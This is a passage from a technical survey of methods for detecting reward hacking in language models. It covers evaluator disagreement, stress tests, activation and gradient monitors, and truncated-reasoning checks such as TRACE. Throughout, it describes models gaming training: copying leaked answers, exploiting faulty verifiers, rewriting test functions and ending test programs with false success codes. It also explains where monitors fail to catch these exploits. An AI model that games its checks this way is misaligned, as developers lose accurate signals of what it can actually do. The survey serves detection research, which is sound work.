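Disagreement and damage rise together across these three runs, but with so few runs, both measures would rank them in the same order one time in six even if the two were unrelated. Disagreement was also a poor guide to the severity of the damage, since it rose by only 3 percent between the last two runs while damage more than tripled.

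The damage measure ignores every moment when accuracy was growing faster than the proxy, which was most of the time. In the run with the weak penalty, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting value close to zero. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that disagreement is a useful warning.

Disagreement has also been used in games and robot simulations to make an agent more cautious. The agent in Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, has five estimators that predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Three simulated annotators also give noisy ratings of the reward. The agent ranks each action by

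μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average prediction, σ_m is the disagreement among the estimators, σ_h is the disagreement among the annotators, and λ, α and β set how much these count. If λ times the weighted disagreement is 1.5, an action with a predicted value of 10 ranks no higher than an undisputed action with a value of 4.

One test was a grid of 100 squares, where reaching the goal earned 10 points but three trap squares each gave 4 points per visit. Over the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the cautious agent 274 times, or 93.6 percent fewer. The average reward per episode was 166 for the ordinary agent and 1.2 for the cautious one. Nearly all of the ordinary agent's reward came from the traps, since 43 visits per episode at 4 points each would give 172. But an agent that avoided the traps and reliably reached the goal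 should have earned close to 10 points, less any penalty for the steps it took, so the cautious agent may often have failed to do what the designer wanted.

It is also unclear where the useful disagreement came from. The five estimators all learn from the same flawed reward, so after enough visits to a trap they should all give it high estimates. Any lasting disagreement about the trap would have to come from the annotators, who were simulated. Singha assumes that the gap between proxy and true reward is small wherever disagreement is small, but a shared error violates that assumption.

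Singha also tested the method on two simulated robots that learn to walk or hop and reports that it kept their behaviour close to the intended movement. To define good walking, Singha trained a separate policy with a penalty on abrupt joint movements and used its typical score as the target. The test therefore relied on someone knowing in advance that jerky movement was the likely exploit.

### Testing one evaluator on altered answers

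A developer with only one evaluator can look for inconsistency in its own scores. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose altering a response in ways that should not matter and seeing whether its score drops. For a language model, the test works like this:

1. Make five versions of the response that differ only in format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or removing headers. The length stays within 5 percent of the original.
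2. Make five more versions that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to its key information.
3. Use other language models to check that the altered versions still mean the same thing.
4. Score all the versions. Let F be the average drop in score from changing the format, and C the average drop from changing the content.
5. Calculate G = F/(F + C), with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and flag the response if G is above 0.6.

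In one of their examples, a judge gave 8.1 out of 10 to a clear summary that human raters scored at 7.9. F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was about 0.35 and the test did not flag it. Another answer was repetitive but full of bullet points and headers. The judge gave it 8.2, while the human raters gave it 5.1. F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, so G was about 1.6. Akter and colleagues say G lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither change raises the score.

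This test assumes that format should not affect quality, instead of assuming that errors are independent. The new assumption requires a little knowledge of the objective, and it is sometimes wrong. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a table may be the best way to compare five phones. Akter and colleagues found that detection was somewhat less accurate for instruction-following than for summaries, and suggest that this is because useful headers can improve a response.

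They tested the idea on 1,200 responses that human raters had labelled, spread equally over summaries, instruction-following, safety refusals and long answers with citations. About 17 percent of the responses were gaming. The stress test was one of three detectors in the full system. Another checked whether the reasoning behind an answer was valid, and the third tracked the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. The abstract gives a precision of 74.2 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent, but these match the results for summaries with GPT-4 as the judge. A comparison over all 1,200 cases gives 71.7 and 75.2 percent, and includes several simpler methods:

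| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.534 |
| Disagreement between judges | 0.66 |
| Disagreement within a reward-model ensemble | 0.687 |
| System without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Full system | 0.734 |

Disagreement is clearly informative here, since flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.29. It comes within five points of the full system without needing the human scores that system also uses.

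Used alone, the stress test caught 76.4 percent of the gaming that depended on format. It missed most of the 450 exploits that Akter and colleagues then put together, which did not depend on format. It caught 14.2 percent of confident fabrications, 11.7 percent of cases where the model simply agreed with the user, and 18.3 percent of invented citations. The detector that compares the judge with human raters caught between 67 and 71 percent of these exploits, but it needs people to judge quality.

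For games and robot control, the equivalent of changing the format is to alter something an exploit might depend on, such as the simulator's physics. An agent that has learned to walk should still walk if gravity is slightly stronger, whereas one that relies on a bug may lose its reward. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from 15 environments and found gaming in 459 of the episodes (21.3 percent). A system of six detectors had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent, so it would have caught about 375 of the gaming episodes and raised about 103 false alarms.

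These figures are weak evidence about detection without the objective, because two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward directly with the true reward. One of the baselines offers a fairer comparison. It is a network that learned to reconstruct episodes that experts had labelled honest, and it flagged new episodes that it reconstructed badly. Its F1 was 0.696, compared with 0.800 for the full system and about 0.35 for flagging everything. However, this baseline measures departure from trusted behaviour rather than disagreement between evaluators.

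### When the evaluator is wrong

Evaluators can score a response too low as well as too high, and their disagreement does not show which of them is mistaken. If four weak judges reject a correct proof and a strong one accepts it, the scores look much the same as when an exploit works on one judge out of five.

Even an expert's answer key can be too narrow. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by the specialists who contributed them. Most answers are numbers that are hard to guess, which should make grading simple. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that the wording of two problems left a convention open, so the grading key allows for the different conventions that the models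 chose.

A detector that relied on an answer key with only one convention would wrongly flag correct answers that used another. Training against such a key would reward a model for guessing which convention the expert had in mind.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed questions from six physics benchmarks. For three benchmarks based on public exercises and exams, they looked at 152 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in only four. In the other 148, either the grading program had rejected a correct answer or the question or its official solution was defective. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the official answer of √6P/18.

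The physicists chose questions that a strong model had failed repeatedly, so their result does not mean that graders are wrong 97 percent of the time. But as models improve, evaluator errors do cause a larger share of disagreements. Suppose a test has 950 sound questions and 50 with a wrong official answer, and a model never gives any of those 50 wrong answers.

- A model that solves 60 percent of the sound questions gets 380 of them wrong. Of its 430 apparent errors, 12 percent are the test's fault.
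- A model that solves 98 percent gets 19 wrong. Of its 69 apparent errors, 72 percent are the test's fault.

The same arithmetic applies to any panel that includes a fixed answer key or an older judge. As the policy improves, more of the disagreements will be over honest answers that the weaker evaluator has misjudged, unless gaming also becomes more common.

Settling such cases takes expert work and access to both evaluators. On CritPt, a benchmark of advanced physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 32.3 percent on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues derived their own solutions to 56 of these and, without changing the questions, scored the model at 82.6 percent. They did not have the official solutions, so they could not trace the difference problem by problem.

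## Changes inside the model: activations and gradients

Evaluators judge what a model has written, but a developer who has the model's weights can also examine how the model produced it. As a language model writes, each layer turns the text so far into lists of numbers called activations. Any response also has a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. Using either as a signal of gaming assumes that gaming involves different internal computation from honest work.

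Some exploits plausibly involve different internal computation from honest work. A model that copies a leaked answer and then writes a solution around it is doing something different from a model that works the problem out, even if the two solutions read alike. A difference is less plausible for other exploits. The boat in CoastRunners probably steered towards targets in the lagoon much as it would have on the course, and a chatbot may praise a bad poem with the same computation it uses to praise a good one. Honest work also varies a lot internally, since adding two numbers has little in common with naming a capital city.

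### Flagging an unusual mechanism

The general approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. A detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like on cases that people trust, then flags later cases where it looks different. This doesn't require anyone to understand everything the model does. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) traces the approach to a 2022 post by Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center.

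In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for measurement tampering, a closely related problem. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, each example has a story, a question about the story, and a fallible measurement of the answer. Some examples form a trusted set, where the measurement is known to be right, and the task is to find the false measurements among the rest.

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt named one of 16 people like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named one of 16 like "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for some of the question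 types.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Addition | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 52.8% |

The detectors did no better than chance on populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on both.

The detectors were nearly as good, and sometimes better, when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed. One detector, which measured distance from the trusted activations in Mistral, had an AUROC of 82.8 percent when the answers agreed and 79.0 percent when they differed. We would expect this under the assumption, because a faulty method is still a different method when it happens to give the right answer. But the detectors may also have been recognising names, since detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test that used only the names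 Alice and Bob.

Using several detectors would not help much. The results of three activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across question types and layers, so they tended to fail on the same ones. A detector based on how much each part of the network affects the answer was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the results.

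An honest change in a model's answers can confuse such a detector. In one set of science questions, the correct answer happened to be "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. The average AUROC for Mistral on this set was 52.4 percent. A detector fitted almost only to "true" answers has little basis for distinguishing an honest "false" from a suspicious one.

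### Outliers in a reward model

These models learned their faulty rules by imitation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, studied responses from chat models that had trained by reinforcement learning, and looked for the anomaly inside the evaluator instead of the policy. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, a layer that makes it costly to keep any information about a response. For each pair of responses in the preference data, training maximises

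log σ(r₁ − r₂) − β · (KL₁ + KL₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The bottleneck represents each response as a normal distribution. KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far the two distributions are from a standard normal, and β sets the price of that distance.

In one dimension, the penalty for a distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). If the model doesn't record a feature, m can stay at 0 and s at 1, which makes the penalty 0. Recording the feature with m = 2 and s = 0.5 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Training therefore pushes the reward model to keep only the features that help it predict preferences.

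The detector then works as follows:

1. Collect responses from the supervised model, which is the chat model before reinforcement learning. Pass them through InfoRM and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of their representations.
2. For each response from the model in training, with representation s, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This is the distance from the mean, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction.
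3. Use the chi-squared distribution to find p, the probability that an ordinary response would be at least this far away.
4. Flag the response if p is below 0.01, and report the share of responses flagged.

In two dimensions, p is e^(−D²/2), so p falls below 0.01 when D² exceeds 9.21. Suppose the representations of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, with no correlation. A response 2 units from the mean in the wide direction has a D² of 4 and a p of 0.14, so the detector does not flag it. A response only 1 unit from the mean in the narrow direction has a D² of 25 and a p of about 0.000004, so the detector flags it.

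By design, the test flags about 1 percent of ordinary responses. If it flags 5 percent during training, about a fifth of those flags would be expected by chance. The 1 percent figure depends on the representations being normally distributed. Miao and colleagues make this approximately true by discarding supervised responses that lie far from the centre. Discarding them reduces the estimated spread, so the test may flag more than 1 percent of the full range of ordinary responses.

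The tests covered four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and 15 datasets. Gaming responses had much larger distances than the trained models' other responses, which mostly overlapped with the supervised model's responses. When a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. InfoRM only analyzed the responses in those runs, so a developer could use it to monitor training that relies on a different reward model.

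The evidence depends on GPT-4's judgement of which responses were gaming. Its instructions described common exploits, including excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. The results therefore show that the distance picks out refusals and padding, which a reader would also notice. They provide little evidence about confident false answers, because any that GPT-4 accepted were counted as ordinary. Such answers might also be close to the centre of InfoRM's representation, since a persuasive falsehood would share the features of a good answer that predict human preference.

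Ordinary reward models don't show the same pattern. Their representations are more scattered, and outliers do not reliably correspond to gaming, perhaps because the models also keep information about subject and wording that makes honest responses look unusual. The choice of distance measure matters too. In one comparison, gaming and ordinary responses overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and the angle between representations did not separate them either. A developer therefore can't expect this test to work on an existing reward model. Miao and colleagues also use their distance measure as a penalty during training, which affects how far anyone can trust it as a signal.

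*The energy loss phenomenon in RLHF*, an earlier paper from the same group, proposes a signal inside the policy. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the activations that enter the final layer, minus the same sum for the activations that leave it. It tends to grow during reinforcement learning, and the paper treats an excessive increase as a sign of gaming. Measuring it takes little compute, but some increase is normal, so someone has to decide how much is excessive.

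### Gradient fingerprints

InfoRM needs a supervised model that is mostly free of gaming. GRIFT, a method from April 2026, looks for two kinds of response within a single checkpoint, so it does not need a trusted policy. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) reason that honest and gaming responses should pull a model's parameters in different directions. Their method has five steps:

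1. Find the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Add a small adapter (a set of extra parameters) to each of these layers and freeze everything else. Calculate the gradient of −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) with respect to the adapters, where x is the prompt and yₜ is each successive token of the response.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving distances, and scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
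4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters, so that each belongs to the cluster with the nearer centre.
5. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with the larger share of honest responses becomes the honest one, and the other becomes the gaming one.

A response whose squared distance is g from the gaming centre and h from the honest centre then gets a score of

e^(−g) / (e^(−g) + e^(−h))

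For example, if g is 0.4 and h is 0.9, the score is 0.62. In the experiments, the inspector was GPT-5.3, a language model that looked for suspicious reasoning without being told what the loophole was.

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested the method on small Qwen models. For maths and code, each prompt contained the correct answer disguised, for example, as a problem number. To check whether a response was honest, they replaced this hint with a wrong one and tested whether the model still succeeded. The logic problems were multiple-choice, which a model can get right by guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound. The table compares the method's F1 scores with those of TRACE, which measures how much reward a shortened chain of thought earns, and of a language model that reads the full reasoning.

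| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Maths, first 15 steps | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The reasoning monitors were older Qwen models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do better.

GRIFT lost its advantage once most responses were gaming. At step 20 of the maths run, 92 percent of responses were gaming and GRIFT's F1 was only 16 percent. The clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size, so it split the gaming responses between the two clusters. On the logic problems, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 83 to 77 percent. Wang, Pham and colleagues reasonably argue that early detection matters more, but a developer who first runs the test late in training could get a misleading result.

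The F1 scores also need a baseline. In a separate comparison of text features at step 10, the team lists 201 gaming and 47 honest responses for logic, and 69 gaming and 325 honest responses for maths. If the detection tests had the same mix, labelling every logic response as gaming would give an F1 of 90 percent for finding gaming, and labelling every maths response as honest would give 90 percent for finding honest responses. Unless the reported F1 is an average over both classes, a detector that ignored the responses would then beat GRIFT on one of the two tasks. The comparison with TRACE is more informative, because both methods were tested on the same responses.

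In the code experiment, between 55 and 59 percent of responses in the "honest" cluster passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 9 or 10 percent in the "gaming" cluster. The fingerprints therefore partly separated honest responses from gaming ones, but over 40 percent of the "honest" cluster was gaming. The inspector rated that cluster 94 to 100 percent honest, and the difference may come partly from reading only the responses nearest the centre.

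Gradients seem to provide useful information beyond activations. On the maths problems at step 10, GRIFT had an F1 of 76 percent, compared with 66 percent for clustering by activations from the same layers and 58 percent for clustering by the text alone. Length does not explain the result, since gaming responses averaged 282 words and honest ones 292. However, GRIFT is slow, with a reported time of 2.8 minutes per response. At that rate, the 256 responses in a typical training step would take 12 hours on the same hardware.

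A larger problem is that the method always finds two clusters and labels one of them gaming. In a run with no gaming, the clusters might separate algebra from geometry. The inspector could notice that both clusters look honest, but the labeling rule only compares them with each other. All three experiments contained plenty of gaming, so they could not show how often the method would label honest behavior as gaming in a run without any.

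### Patterns that someone has to interpret

Any method that finds patterns without labels leaves the problem of naming them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a small network to compress a coding model's activations at each token into a short summary that it could use to predict the next summary. They clustered these summaries. In one response, the clusters separated mathematical reasoning from later reasoning about the evaluator, and from code that exploited the evaluator with an object that counts as equal to anything.

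In many gaming responses, the summaries moved towards the clusters associated with gaming before the first passage that a judge marked as gaming, so they could serve as an early warning. However, identifying those clusters required labelled examples, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test the unlabelled version as a monitor.

Sparse autoencoders can also find patterns in activations, by rewriting them as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can often name what a feature responds to. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study agents that received 0.02 points for each message they sent in certain phases of their task. One feature responded to duplicate messages, which prompted the researchers to investigate. They found that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries,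 which earned nothing, and a search of the text confirmed both habits.

Such a feature is easy to mislabel. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used reward to choose which activations an autoencoder learned from, and obtained features that separated good responses from bad ones. Control tests showed that the features mostly reflected whether a response contained a complete, well-formed answer, rather than the quality of its reasoning. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 75 to 83 percent on the same distinction. Without these controls, a researcher might have reported an internal signal of bad reasoning when the model had only run out of space to finish its answer.

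### Monitors trained on known exploits

Labels remove this ambiguity, and monitors that use them perform well. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the activations of the two versions apart, then applied it to versions whose training data contained between 5 and 90 percent reward hacking. Its output matched GPT-4o's classification of the answers with an F1 of 76 to 95 percent. Developers already use simple classifiers of this kind in production to catch misuse such as cybercrime, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026).

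Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their main monitor on activations from GPT-OSS-20B at a point when the model hardly ever gamed its tests. The activations came from running the model on reasoning and code, written by another language model, in which a programmer used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or never thought of one. After reinforcement learning had made gaming common, the unchanged monitor distinguished gaming tokens from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.5 percent. It caught every gaming response in a set of 553 and raised 14 false alarms, 10 of them on responses where a judge had also marked reasoning related to an exploit.

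Neither monitor meets this report's definition of a signal, because people supplied examples of the exploits. The invented programmers used the same three exploits as the later model, such as ending the test program early with a success code. This approach is useful against failures that people expect, but the experiment does not show whether the monitor would detect a fourth exploit.

Wu and Tang (2026) describe a borderline case in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. The sentences in each pair were as similar as possible, except that one involved an easy but illegitimate solution. They averaged the difference in a model's activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and used the other 20 pairs as a check. They scored each response by how far its activations pointed in that direction.

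Wu and Tang applied the score to two small models that could rewrite the function that tested their code. The score separated rewritten tests from honest attempts with an AUROC of 97 percent, even though the detector had been given no examples of coding exploits. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style reached only 51 to 57 percent. But Wu and Tang had to guess that gaming would resemble a shortcut, and that guess might fail for a chatbot that makes every answer longer. They also tried directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated, which tracked gaming less well, and they needed labels to find out which of the three directions worked best. The exploit could also have been found by searching the code for a rewritten test function.

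### What counts as drift

Many of these methods compare a model with an earlier version of itself, and all training changes a model's activations. It helps to separate two causes of the change. The model may write different text, or it may represent the same text differently because its parameters have changed. If A(text, model) is the average score that a detector gives to a set of texts when a particular model reads them, the total change is

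A(new, new) − A(old, old) = [A(new, old) − A(old, old)] + [A(new, new) − A(new, old)]

The first bracket compares the old model's scores on the new and old text. The second compares the new and old models' scores on the same new text. Suppose the score is 0.30 for the old model on its own text, 0.55 for the old model on the new text, and 0.50 for the new model on the new text. The change in text then raises the score by 0.25 and the change in parameters lowers it by 0.05, for a total rise of 0.20.

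InfoRM's detector avoids the second kind of change because the reward model that processes the responses stays fixed. GRIFT compares responses from the same checkpoint, so it does not have to compare parameters over time. A common dictionary of features helps methods that do compare checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one sparse autoencoder on activations from every checkpoint and then freezes it, so that each feature has the same meaning throughout. If each checkpoint had its own autoencoder, feature 500 at the start of training would be unrelated to feature 500 at the end.

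Some evidence suggests that the representations themselves stay fairly stable. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that they shared most of their features. Wu and Tang extracted their shortcut direction again after reinforcement learning, and its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. The monitor that Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared in advance also could not have worked so well if training had greatly changed the activations it read.

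Even so, a large change in how a model represents text need not mean that it is gaming. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) defines representation drift as the second bracket above, using a classifier's score between 0 and 1. In one set of runs, penalising responses that the classifier flagged largely suppressed gaming, yet the score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32.

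The direction of a change is more informative than its size if developers know how the same quantity behaves in honest training. Wu and Tang checked this by training the same models without access to the test function. The shortcut score stayed flat in those runs but rose with gaming when the models could rewrite the tests. For a new exploit, though, developers would rarely have a run without the loophole.

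## Reward obtained with too little reasoning

A model that takes its answer from somewhere other than its reasoning can often give that answer before the reasoning is finished. In one maths problem, a horse moves around a chessboard like a knight, gaining and losing carrots, and the task is to find how many it can end up with. The prompt began with the correct answer, 0, disguised as a problem number. A model trained on such prompts calculated that the horse would be left with 2 carrots, confirmed that the route was possible, and then concluded that the answer was 0.

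TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a detector developed by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, is based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task. If so, a gaming model should be able to earn the reward with only a small part of its written reasoning, even if the full text looks long and sensible.

### How TRACE works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a response and cut its chain of thought at several points, measured as percentages of its length.
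2. At each cut, add markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Score the forced answers with the ordinary proxy reward. For maths, average the reward of five sampled answers. For code, generate one program and use the share of tests it passes.
4. Plot the reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score (it is unrelated to AUROC).
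5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the starting policy's average.

Here is an invented example with five cuts:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming response | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |

If straight lines connect the points, the area under each quarter of the curve is its average height times 0.25. The total area is 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.95 for the gaming response and 0.25 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.7) = 0.25 for the honest one. If the starting policy's average area is 0.35, TRACE flags only the gaming response.

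The threshold is based on the idea that the starting policy mostly earns reward on the easiest problems, which need the least reasoning. A trained model that needs even less reasoning on harder problems is therefore suspicious.

Earlier researchers tested whether models rely on their reasoning by forcing them to answer early and checking whether that answer matched the final one. TRACE compares rewards instead. The difference matters when a verifier wrongly accepts any negative number, because a model might answer −3 when its reasoning is cut at one point and −17 when it is cut at the next, and both answers would earn full reward.

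### Leaked answers and faulty verifiers

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted leaked answers and faulty verifiers as loopholes in maths and coding tasks. The maths prompts with leaked answers began with the solution, presented as a problem number. The coding prompts contained a working program and an instruction that the model should not use it, or should admit cheating if it did. The faulty verifiers accepted any negative number in maths and any program containing the keyword "else" in coding. Most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

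To label gaming responses, the team used a wrong hint, as in the gradient-fingerprint experiments, or rescored the response with a sound verifier. They compared their method with language models that read the full reasoning and judged whether it was genuine, using a 72-billion-parameter model for maths and a 32-billion-parameter model for code. The team reports gains over these monitors of more than 65 percent in maths and more than 30 percent in code.

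One test gave problems with and without leaks to a 3-billion-parameter model that had trained on leaked answers. In maths, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE held at about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. The monitor must have missed nearly all the gaming in code, but TRACE's 0.6 is not strong either, because flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67 if half of them were gaming.

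In another test, only part of the data was flawed, as might happen in real training. TRACE's F1 score rose above 0.8 soon after gaming began, both when about a quarter of the maths problems had leaked answers and when half had a faulty verifier.

The monitors were weak partly because they looked for logical errors, and larger policies made fewer of them. Increasing the monitor from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped only a little. But some of the exploits the monitors missed were visible in the text. In one response, the reasoning ended with n = 22, but the answer was −22. A stronger monitor would probably notice this, so the gap between TRACE and a current monitor may be smaller than it was with these monitors.

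A high TRACE score also shows only that the model could have earned the reward early. A student who has seen the answer key can still work through the problem, but would pass if stopped at any point. The team partly controlled for this in its main comparison by giving the same leaky prompts to models trained without leaks. But those models had never been rewarded for noticing the problem number, and a more capable honest model might notice it anyway.

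### Why length and KL divergence did not help

Like KL divergence, the length of the chain of thought was easy to compute but failed as a signal of gaming in these experiments, because it changed in similar ways whether or not the training data contained a loophole. The TRACE score rose sharply in the gaming runs, but in the honest runs it stayed flat, or fell when the team used a different training algorithm.

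Reasoning length is not a reliable signal of gaming, because a model can copy an answer and still write a full page of reasoning around it, and the reward does not discourage this. KL divergence is unreliable too, because legitimate learning also changes a policy.

Other exploits do affect response length or KL divergence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes runs in which a model earned reward with repetitive or meaningless text while its KL divergence rose. It also describes a length bias, in which the median response grows steadily, typically between steps 100 and 200, while the share of correct answers stops rising. In both cases, the guide identifies the problem by comparing the change with a measure closer to the objective, either an independent judge's score or the share of correct answers. Without that comparison, a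 rise in length or KL divergence would be ambiguous.

Response length can also collapse during training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Late in one run, the model's responses became very long and its reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the answer and the required format, and the reward recovered to about its previous level. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking, although the short responses would suit someone who only wanted the predictions.

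### Naming the loophole

TRACE scores can also help a developer find out how responses are gaming the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided responses into two clusters by TRACE score alone, showed a language model samples from both, and asked it how the clusters differed. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. It did not when the groups were based on the chain-of-thought monitor's verdicts instead.

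This is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because the prompt revealed much of the answer. It told the language model that the data contained gaming cases and that these "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts". The experiment therefore shows that the TRACE clusters were clean enough for a reader to confirm a suspected loophole, but not that a reader with no suspicion would have found it.

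### Measuring commitment instead of reward

TRACE has to compute a reward at every cut. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by comparing each forced answer with the model's final answer. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens, sample five answers at each cut, and find the earliest cut at which at least four of the five match the final answer.

A 3-billion-parameter model attempted 50 school maths problems, each with and without a hint that gave the correct answer. Without the hint, the median response committed to its answer after 73 percent of the reasoning, compared with 3 percent with the hint. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two conditions apart.

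| Measure | All 50 problems | 40 problems solved both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Point of first strong commitment | 87.8% | 93.1% |
| Largest minus smallest share of matching answers | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Average share of answers that do not match | 90.4% | 98.0% |

The original idea was that honest reasoning would show reversals, in which a model moves towards an answer and then away from it. A measure of these reversals had an AUROC of only 52 percent.

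The right-hand column is better than the left, but the model could solve those 40 problems without the hint, so many of its hinted responses might not count as gaming under the test that Wang, Joshi and colleagues used. The hint also stayed in the prompt when the model had to answer early. The experiment therefore shows that the method detects an available answer, but not that it detects whether the model relied on that answer. The model also had not learned to game through training.

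Checking whether early answers match the final one, instead of whether they earn reward, has another drawback. A model that exploits the negative-number loophole with a different number each time its reasoning is cut short would still earn full reward, so TRACE would flag it. The matching check would miss it because its early answers would differ from its final one.

Both methods are too slow to run on every response. Cutting a 300-token chain of thought every 30 tokens requires about 50 forced answers. Shen and colleagues recommend using their method to rank responses for closer inspection.

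### Honest answers that come early

The assumption fails if the task needs little reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answer multiple-choice questions before they had finished reasoning. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the early answers usually matched the final ones from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. A detector that read the models' activations could stop the reasoning early and save up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

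A model that answers MMLU questions by recalling facts, without gaming the test, would get a high TRACE score. Larger models in the DeepSeek family also tended to reach their final answers sooner, so a threshold set on a small model would produce false positives on a large one.

Multiple-choice questions are a further difficulty because guessing earns reward. With four options, a model that knows nothing until its last step has expected rewards of 0.25 at the first four cuts and 1 at the end, which gives an area of 0.34. The same model would score only 0.125 on questions with numerical answers. The difference between the scores of honest and gaming responses is therefore smaller, and training can make models rely on their reasoning even less. Wang, Joshi and colleagues saw this effect of training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where they think the models were probably guessing.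 The logic problems on which TRACE did worse than the gradient fingerprints of Wang, Pham and colleagues were also multiple-choice.

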